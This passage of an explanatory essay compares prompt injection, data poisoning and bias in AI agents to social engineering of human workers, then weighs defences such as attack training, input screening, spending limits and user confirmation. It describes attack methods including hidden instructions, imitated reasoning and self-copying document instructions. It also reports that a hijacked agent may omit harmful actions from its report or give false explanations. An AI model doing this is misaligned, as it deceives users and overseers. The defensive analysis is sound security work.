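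In March 2026, OpenAI argued that the most effective attacks on agents now work by deception. It compared an agent to a customer service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to or threaten this worker. The employer expects a few of them to succeed, so its software limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI recommends that anyone who connects a model to an application ask what controls a human worker would need in the same position, and build those.

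Some experimental evidence supports the comparison. Korgul and colleagues found that planted text worked up to nearly six times as often when it mentioned the task the user had set. Fraudsters do much the same in spear phishing, where they write an email for one victim.

### The case against

The Decoder rejected the comparison in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, its article on OpenAI's December post. It argued that phishing exploits people's inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits the way language models are built. Employers can train people but must rely on the developer to repair a model. The Decoder said that by equating the two, OpenAI shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that agents may fall for scams because people do.

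Some security researchers attribute prompt injection to a design flaw, whereas OpenAI attributes it to gullibility. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Fortune that prompt injection could even be called "a feature, not a bug" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers*). He explained that an ordinary browser treats web pages as untrusted and only displays them, but an AI browser lets their content shape its behaviour. George Chalhoub of University College London said that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

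The share of attacks a defence must stop to be acceptable also depends on whether the comparison is with social engineering or web security. An employer might be pleased if staff rejected 95% of fraudulent requests, but Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that in web security, stopping 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade".

OpenAI can answer the charge that it is shifting responsibility. Its March advice is mostly for the people who build agents, and it had already conceded in December that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult. But The Decoder's complaint has some basis, because OpenAI also asked users in the December post to check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. David C of the NCSC starts from the design flaw but reaches much the same practical conclusion as OpenAI, that builders should limit what a confused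 model can do.

Critics can reply that limiting the damage does not repair the flaw, but recent evidence counts slightly against them. In July 2026, The Decoder itself reported that Claude Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers. That report was based on a zero success rate for attacks, which depended on two extra layers of software. Without them, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. The developer made the repair, as The Decoder had said it should, but did so without giving the model a separate channel for instructions.

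OpenAI also expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will resist social engineering better than a person. But Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance, and the link could easily have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Resistance seemed to depend more on how each developer trained its models. This suggests that gullibility is not the whole problem, because if it were, more capable models should already resist better.

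In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan call current models far more gullible than people. They also blame prompt injection on models receiving trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel. They write that nobody knows how much of the problem comes from how the models work and how much from how developers train them.

The two accounts are compatible. A stranger's text can direct an agent at all because instructions and data share a channel. After a developer trains the model to refuse the obvious attacks, many of those that still succeed can be described as social engineering.

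### Text that only a machine would obey

A swindler has to tell the victim something the victim will believe, whereas an attacker can give an agent instructions that no person ever sees. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes a document that looked like a company's policy on meetings. The researcher who wrote the document, Bargury, had included 300 words of instructions to ChatGPT, formatted so that a human reader would probably miss them.

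This difference comes partly from how software displays documents. A developer could, in principle, give an agent only the text a person would see.

It is harder to find a human parallel for text that imitates the model's own reasoning, because a swindler can forge a letter from a clerk's boss but can't insert a thought into the clerk's head. Of the 27 attack strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in their competition, imitating the model's reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, compared with 3.2% for all attempts.

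The next two strategies were telling the agent to stop thinking critically (4.1%) and offering rewards or threatening punishment (4.0%). Dziemian and colleagues class both as social engineering. The average attempt combined about four strategies, so these figures can't show which one made an attempt succeed. They also give little reason to think that either the human tactics or the machine-only ones dominate.

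*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), which presents the SEA benchmark, points out that earlier tests of agents mostly covered planted instructions and not manipulation through conversation. Its results show that an agent can resist one well and the other badly.

### One attack, many copies

Criminals already send the same phishing email to thousands of people, but those people differ in experience, mood and suspicion, whereas every copy of a model has the same parameters. Anthropic warns that a single instruction planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing a target.

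Different models can share a weakness. One participant in the competition wrote 63 successful attacks by making minimal changes to a single template, and together these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Korgul and colleagues found that attacks that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant model they tested, also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average. For attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the least resistant, the figure was 39.1%.

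Agents can also pass an attack on. Willison (2026) describes a demonstration by Håkon Måløy, who hid instructions in a Word document. When Microsoft's Copilot used the document as a source for a new one, it could copy the instructions across, and the new document could then affect the next. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the flaw before Måløy published it, but had no fix for the whole class of attack. The nearest human equivalent is a chain letter, but people know when they are forwarding one.

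Agents built on the same model still differ in their tools, instructions and tasks. A fake invoice can't take money through an agent that can't make payments. The sixfold effect that Korgul and colleagues measured also suggests that a generic attack will often fail.

### Attackers can try again

A clerk who rejects a false invoice may remember it and warn the rest of the office. An agent usually won't remember the invoice in its next session unless the surrounding software keeps a record, so the attacker can revise it and send it again.

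Even a low success rate then becomes a serious risk. Suppose that an attack succeeds 1% of the time and that the attempts are independent, which means that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. All 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The assumption of independence can be roughly right over a few attempts. For the strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 described in the last section, it predicts a 38% success rate after ten attempts, close to the 33.6% that The Decoder reported, but its prediction for 100 attempts is far too high.

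The reason is clearest in a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 5 as it operated a computer through the screen. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of them succeeded. If every attempt had had that same chance, independently of the others, the attacker would have won at least once in

1 − 0.9946²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66, or 66%,

of the scenarios, which is about nine of the 14. It won in one. All of its roughly 15 successes came in that scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked, and the other 13 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts.

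Attempts can also depend on one another in a way that helps the attacker, because attackers learn from earlier attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. Against several models, successes rose faster for a while, possibly because someone had found an effective approach and reused it.

Anthropic notes that attackers outside a test usually don't know how their target is set up, and that every attempt increases their risk of detection. David C advises firms to watch for failed tool calls, which may come from someone still refining an attack. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the same model avoids much of this risk.

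Willison recounts a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to Fernando Irarrázaval's assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded. Google suspended an account because so many emails were arriving, which would also have hindered a real attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 6,000 straight failures would be practically impossible, so the true rate for these attackers must have been much lower. Willison still warns that a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

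Outcomes are also not independent when many copies of an agent receive the same text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster sends an invoice to 100 clerks, each with an independent 1% chance of paying it. There is a 63% chance that at least one pays, but more than four payments would be very unlikely. If the fraudster instead sends it to 100 identical agents, there might be a 1% chance that the wording works on all of them and a 99% chance that it works on none. The average number of payments is one in both cases, but an insurer would worry much more about the agents because all 100 could pay at once.

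Real agents fall between these extremes. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half of them worked again, but many did not.

### Speed and the fear of punishment

The Arup employee made 15 transfers over about a week, and a conversation with head office at any point might have stopped them. In one of the controlled tests described earlier, an AI browser went through a whole phishing scam in under four minutes, which leaves little time for anyone to intervene.

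Schneier and Raghavan argue that people have an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop and think when something feels wrong. A restaurant worker who isn't sure whether to hand over cash will ask the manager, while a model tends to decide on its own.

People's reflex to stop when something seems wrong is not very dependable. Schneier and Raghavan themselves recall a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. Developers can also build agents that stop. OpenAI's Operator, for example, sometimes stopped to ask the user when it encountered a dark pattern. Schneier and Raghavan call agents' lack of this reflex an engineering deficiency, so this difference may shrink as agents improve.

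A clerk who pays a false invoice may lose their job, and one who steals may go to prison. A model has no job or liberty to lose. But punishment mainly deters people who know they are doing wrong, such as a bookkeeper who takes bribes. It does less to protect an employee who honestly believes the boss has approved a payment. This difference therefore weakens the comparison between an agent and a corrupt insider more than the comparison between an agent and a victim of fraud.

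Fraudsters also use fear to pressure people. The competition results suggest that threats may work on models too, even though the attacker cannot carry them out.

A person who realises they have been tricked can still call the bank. Dziemian and colleagues warn that an agent following an attacker's instructions may omit the harmful action from its final message or give a plausible but false explanation. The user may then have no reason to look further.

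### Repairing every copy at once

Having many identical copies of an agent also helps its developer. OpenAI trained a language model to attack its Atlas agent. The attacker tests each attack in a simulator first and sees the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. In one successful attack, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply.

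OpenAI trained its Atlas agent on prompt injection attacks and gave the new version to every user. According to The Decoder, the agent now catches the resignation email and asks the user what to do. An employer who trains one clerk to spot a scam still has to train the others.

The gains can be large. In the computer test with 14 scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 7.14% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.54% for Opus 5. Phishing training would have to cut the number of people deceived by more than 90% to match that.

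A repair covers only the weaknesses that the developer knows about or that the training happens to reach. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", a set of automatic safeguards, the default on most plans for its coding agent. In a test it had commissioned, none of 720 attacks had succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Later that month, Willison reports, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. The model didn't follow a planted instruction, so this was not prompt injection in the usual sense. But many users probably had the same weakness, because they shared the same default.

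Developers also can't update every copy of a model. People who download an open model and run it themselves keep the old version until they replace it.

### How well the comparison fits each route

Prompt injection seems the closest match to social engineering, because an outsider misleads the agent while it works. The restructuring email fits the comparison well, since it could also have deceived a busy employee. The comparison works poorly for instructions that people can't see or that imitate a model's reasoning, even though they reach the agent the same way.

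Data poisoning fits the comparison less well. When a backdoored agent misdirects a payment, nobody is lying to it at that moment. If the attacker deceived anyone, it was the developer who accepted the poisoned data or the firm that installed the model. The comparison with a recruited spy is also imperfect. In their RUSI commentary, Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones because they will be better at learning how to avoid detection. That could apply to a model that schemes against its owner, but a simple backdoor doesn't need that skill to stay hidden.

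An embedded bias is more like a human prejudice or habit than like being deceived, because it can do harm even when nobody is trying to mislead the agent. If a dishonest seller exploits the bias with a false badge or an invented review, this is ordinary deception. When researchers tested people and agents on the same web pages, both fell for some of the same tricks.

Lies that an agent finds through a web search may fit the comparison best. The fake product pages that Bi and colleagues planted contained no instructions and could have misled a human shopper in the same way. The content an attacker supplies is therefore a better guide to whether the comparison holds than how that content reaches the agent.

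| What the attacker supplies | Typical route | Resemblance to deceiving a person |
|---|---|---|
| False facts, such as invented reviews | Poisoned web pages, or the exploitation of a bias | Very close, because the same page could mislead a shopper |
| A false identity or claim of permission | Prompt injection | Close, though a clerk often has more ways to check |
| Hidden commands or imitated reasoning | Prompt injection | Distant, because a person would not see them or would not take them as orders |
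| Training examples that create a backdoor | Data poisoning | Distant, because the attacker deceives the developer and not the agent |

A familiar kind of deception could still do widespread harm when it targets AI agents. Fake reviews are an old trick, but a single set could mislead every agent that searches for the product.

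## Which defences against social engineering carry over to agents?

OpenAI advises builders to copy the controls that employers place on human workers. Employers filter email, cap what each person can spend, require a phone call before an unusual payment, vet people before hiring them, and train staff to spot fraud. Some of these controls do little to protect even human workers, and others work quite differently on a model.

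### Training on attacks

Many employers run phishing drills in which anyone who clicks the link in a fake email sees a page of advice. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of such drills at UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system. The trial, run in 2023, randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups. Four groups got different versions of the advice page, while the control group saw only an error message.

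Over eight months, the trained groups' click rate per email was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The content of the email mattered far more than the training. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy fooled 30.8%. By the end, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once. Employees who had recently taken the hospital system's required annual general security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

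One likely reason is that few people read the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later than those who left it unfinished. People who finish may already be more careful, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because finishing a plain-text page brought no such benefit.

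A phishing drill may even do slight harm. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 drills involving 19,341 university employees. Employees who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people. After allowing for those differences, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the advice page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the click.

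The increase largely disappeared when the page explained how to report a suspicious message or framed the lesson around emotions and mental shortcuts, but it grew slightly when the page pointed out the warning signs in that particular email.

Developers train models directly on attacks that have worked, and a model can't skip this training the way a person can close a training page. The gains can be large, as the fall of more than 90% between two versions of Claude Opus showed. But training on more attacks doesn't always make an agent safer.

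He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, used two automated tools to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The first tool succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and the second on 33.39%. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, the first tool collected 7,132 working attacks and the second 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11 of 40.

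A difference of eight tasks could be chance, and the researchers had picked the 40 tasks because an untrained model had failed them. But the same pattern appeared in three of their four comparisons. They think the main problem is repetition. Once an attack tool finds an approach that works, it tends to keep rewording it, so the model trains on thousands of examples that cover only a few weaknesses.

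The PIPETTE method rewards the attacking model for finding a new approach and trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average in a standard test. Attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks.

Training can also make an agent so cautious that it stops work whenever it reads something suspicious. Such an agent will resist most attacks but finish little. He, Wang and colleagues therefore measured how often attacks succeeded, how often the agent completed the user's task while under attack, and how often it completed the task when there was no attack. With no attack, the trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks, slightly more than the original model's 61.86%.

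The PIPETTE result and the university drills both suggest that habits that apply to any message, such as reporting it or checking an action against the request, protect better than a list of warning signs from the last attack. This is only a reasonable guess, because the two studies are so different.

Good results against a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts. For this reason, *CoER* (2026) proposes training the attacker and the defender against each other. *RAISED* (2026), which describes another training method, restricts its claims to fixed attacks. It also reports a test with an adaptive attack tool, but in most cases the tool never achieved a first success to build on, so the paper does not count the result as evidence of security.

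Resistance to prompt injection can also weaken from one release to the next. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable declines. Mythos 5 nevertheless did well on the Gray Swan benchmark. Given these mixed results, a firm should not assume that a new model is safer in every setting.

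### Screening what comes in

Email filters stop far more than training does. UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). Even if the filter caught 99.9% of malicious messages, roughly 15,000 a month could still get through:

15,000,000 × 0.001 = 15,000.

That is about two for every three of the roughly 23,000 employees. These are round figures from a magazine published by CDW, a technology vendor. The messages that get past a filter are probably more convincing than the ones it stops.

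The counterpart for agents is software that inspects text before the model reads it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) tested this on six agents that passed messages to one another. Attacks hidden in tool results had succeeded 43% of the time. Cleaning the text that entered and left each agent reduced such attacks by 78%, which would leave a success rate of about 9%.

Filters do worse against requests that read like ordinary business, and researchers have defeated them in tests and in at least one commercial product.

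Blocking can also interfere with legitimate work. Zorz notes that some detectors discard the whole message when they find an attack in it. If the message also contained an invoice that the agent needed, the agent can't finish its task even though the attack was stopped. An employee can look in the spam folder for a missing invoice, whereas an agent may not know that one was sent.

### Limits on what an agent can do

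In OpenAI's example of a support worker, software limits how much each customer can receive in refunds. The limit protects the employer even when a customer deceives the worker.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 dishonest customers approach an AI support agent and 1% of them succeed. With a limit of $50 each, the expected loss is

1,000 × 0.01 × $50 = $500.

With a limit of $5,000, it would be $50,000, although the agent is just as easy to deceive. But a limit per customer is not enough, because many copies of an agent can fail in the same way at once. If the same wording worked every time, 1,000 customers could take $50,000 even at $50 each. A daily limit of $2,000 on all refunds would prevent this, but on a busy day some honest customers would have to wait.

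Employers also separate duties. One clerk may enter a supplier's new bank details while another approves the payment, so a fraudster must deceive both. Two agents give less protection if they run on the same model and read the same email, because the text that misleads one may well mislead the other. A better second check would be a person, or a simple program that compares the payment with the supplier's existing record.

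Telling an agent to stay within its role protects much less than removing the tools it doesn't need. In the system that Nandy tested, the agents had instructions about their limits, yet 67% of them could be made to exceed those limits. Giving each agent only the tools for its own role completely stopped attackers from using one agent to gain another's powers. Combined with screening, monitoring and messages signed to show their source, this restriction reduced the overall success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. These figures come from a single system and don't show how much of the overall improvement came from restricting the tools.

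Safe Url, a safeguard in ChatGPT, applies a similar limit to information. It is designed to detect when an action would send something the assistant learned in the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. OpenAI uses the same mechanism when its Atlas browser opens a page or saves a bookmark, and when deep research searches the web or follows a link. Small apps that run inside ChatGPT have a related check, which looks for unexpected communications and asks for the user's consent.

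Safe Url can work without determining whether an email is true. In the restructuring attack, for example, it would only have to detect that the agent was about to send an employee's name and address to an outside website. OpenAI describes it as a backstop for the rare cases in which its safety training fails, but gives no figures for how often it works. Safe Url protects only information, so an agent that makes payments needs a separate spending limit.

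### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Builders can take the separation of duties further by dividing the agent itself. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan before the agent reads any emails. A second model reads the emails, but it has no tools and can return only certain kinds of value, such as a date or an amount. Ordinary software then carries out the plan using those values.

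The accounts agent's plan might be to read the supplier number and amount from each invoice, find the supplier's bank account in the firm's own records, and pay if the amount matches an order. Suppose an invoice contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The second model may well follow the instruction, but it cannot send email. If it returns a sentence where an amount is required, the software rejects the output.

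This works much like the parameterised query that blocks SQL injection, because the outside text can only fill a blank. The protection is just as narrow, since an attacker who can't add a step to the plan can still put a false amount in the blank. If the plan took the bank account from the invoice instead of the firm's records, a fraudster could redirect the payment without giving the agent any instructions.

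The drawback is that the agent can't change its plan in response to what it reads. If an email said that a new invoice replaced last week's, the agent would pay both unless its plan allowed for replacements. A request such as "deal with whatever this customer needs" can't be planned in advance. Builders can let the planning model see some of the outside text, but attackers could then use that text to influence the plan.

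This design therefore suits repetitive work like paying invoices much better than open-ended research. Like a clerk who accepts only correctly completed forms, it is hard to trick but frustrating to deal with when something unusual happens.

### Asking the user to confirm

A careful clerk who receives new bank details for a supplier will phone the supplier on a number already on file. The call helps because it bypasses the message and reaches someone who knows the truth. The Arup employee discovered the fraud by speaking to head office, but only after he had made the transfers. An agent with the tools can make such checks too, though the agents in the SEA benchmark skipped most of the checks available to them.

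The usual substitute is to ask the user to approve the action, but the user may know only what the agent has reported. A supplier who gets a phone call can say at once that the bank details are wrong, while a user asked to approve a payment to that supplier may not know the correct account number.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has compromised their agent. Each of the 303 participants, most of whom used AI often, received three tasks from a set of nine. In one task, hidden text in a job application changed the agent's ranking of candidates. In another, the agent inflated a travel company's prices to steer the user to its rival. The participants did not know that the study was about security. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

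| Warning | Share who noticed something |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work | 25.0% |

With only the notice at the start, 2.7% of people correctly identified the attack. People who noticed something wrong did not always understand it, and three-quarters remained unaware even with the interrupting alert. That alert also appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real product would first need a way to detect suspicious output, which is much of the original problem.

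Alerts helped most where people could easily check the answer. In a web search task, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the initial notice to 50% with the alert. In the travel task, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%, probably because people had to compare the details of several journeys to check the answer.

Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants felt sure that they could spot problems with AI, but the more confident ones noticed no more attacks than the others. Warnings could also backfire. People who saw an alert but still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, apparently because they took the alert as a sign of a well-made product.

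The exact percentages may be unreliable, because Li and colleagues say in one place that each type of warning went to about 100 people and in another that the groups had 183, 60 and 60 people. The low overall rate is still consistent with the earlier study of dark patterns, in which supervisors often approved the choices that OpenAI's Operator referred to them.

Asking users to confirm an agent's actions works best when the requests are rare and easy to check. The software should write each request from the tool call, because a misled agent may describe its action wrongly. "Send €4,000 to an account this supplier has never used" gives the user specific details to question, unlike "Continue with payment?"

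### Vetting and monitoring

The defences so far mostly deal with what an agent reads or does while working. Martin and Mercer's RUSI commentary also considers what to do before giving it access. They argue that the principles of protecting against human insiders apply to AI too. They divide this protection into measures taken before trusting someone, such as vetting, and measures taken after granting access, such as continuous monitoring. Both rest on foundations such as governance and risk management.

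These checks are the main defence against data poisoning and embedded bias. A filter that scans the agent's input for hostile text can miss a backdoor's trigger, which may be an ordinary phrase in the user's own work. A biased agent can make a bad choice without reading anything hostile. Spending limits still reduce the damage, but they will not reveal that an agent keeps choosing the worse of two suppliers within its budget. Detecting either problem requires examining the model and its training data.

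Developers can begin by recording where their training data came from, so that they can trace and remove a bad source. They can also search the data for planted examples. This worked for Lamerton and Roger when about 3% of the data was poisoned. But Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in the largest model they tested with a share of poisoned data nearly 20,000 times smaller, and the same search could easily fail at that level.

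A firm that downloads a ready-made model can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since then, but the original may contain a backdoor. Checking a job applicant's passport has the same limitation, since it confirms their identity but not whom they work for.

Any firm, including one that only rents its model, can still test it in the setting where it will work. To look for bias, it can give the agent pairs of tasks that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the order of suppliers or the customer's nationality. It has to repeat them many times. Suppose 19% of an agent's programs are normally insecure and some irrelevant detail raises this to 27%, about the size of the effect that CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1. By a standard formula, the number of programs needed in each condition for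 an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.27 × 0.73) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 430.

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The firm should repeat the test after every update, since a new version can reverse an old preference.

Such tests rarely reveal a backdoor, because the tester would have to guess its trigger. The safeguards that Boisvert and colleagues tried on poisoned agents also mostly failed. The remaining chance to catch a backdoor is to monitor the agent after it starts work. A firm can keep its own record of every tool call and compare it with what the user asked for. This could prevent later bad payments, though it may not prevent the first.

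Martin and Mercer say that personnel security specialists struggle to find reliable early signs of a human insider, and that it is even harder to know what to look for in an AI. An agent will not show human warning signs such as spending beyond a salary, but a firm can log everything it does through its tools, which no employer could do with a person.

Of these defences, only limiting an agent's authority reduces the harm from all three of prompt injection, data poisoning and embedded bias, but it does not remove their causes.

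| Defence for people, and its counterpart for agents | Evidence with people | Evidence with agents | Routes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness training; training models on attacks | 1.7 points fewer clicks in the hospital trial | Large gains in some tests, but attackers who adapt still succeed | Prompt injection |
| Mail filtering; screening what the agent reads | Blocks about half of one hospital system's email, though thousands of malicious messages may remain | Reduced one type of attack by 78% in one system; weak against plausible business requests | Prompt injection and some poisoned documents |
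| Spending limits and separation of duties; least privilege and Safe Url | Common practice, with no trial results to set beside the phishing studies | Overall attack success fell from 31.2% to 4.2% in one system that also used other defences | All three, by limiting the damage |
| Fixed forms and procedures; keeping untrusted text from choosing actions | No comparable measurements | Blocks added actions by design, but not false values; unsuitable for open-ended tasks | Prompt injection |
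| Calling back; confirmation by the user | A conversation with head office exposed the Arup fraud, but too late | Between 8.6% and 25.0% of users noticed a compromised agent | Mainly prompt injection; others if the user can check the result |
| Vetting and monitoring; checking data and models, testing and logging | Little solid evidence | Data searches found planted examples at about 3%; repeated tests can reveal bias but rarely backdoors | Mainly data poisoning and embedded bias |
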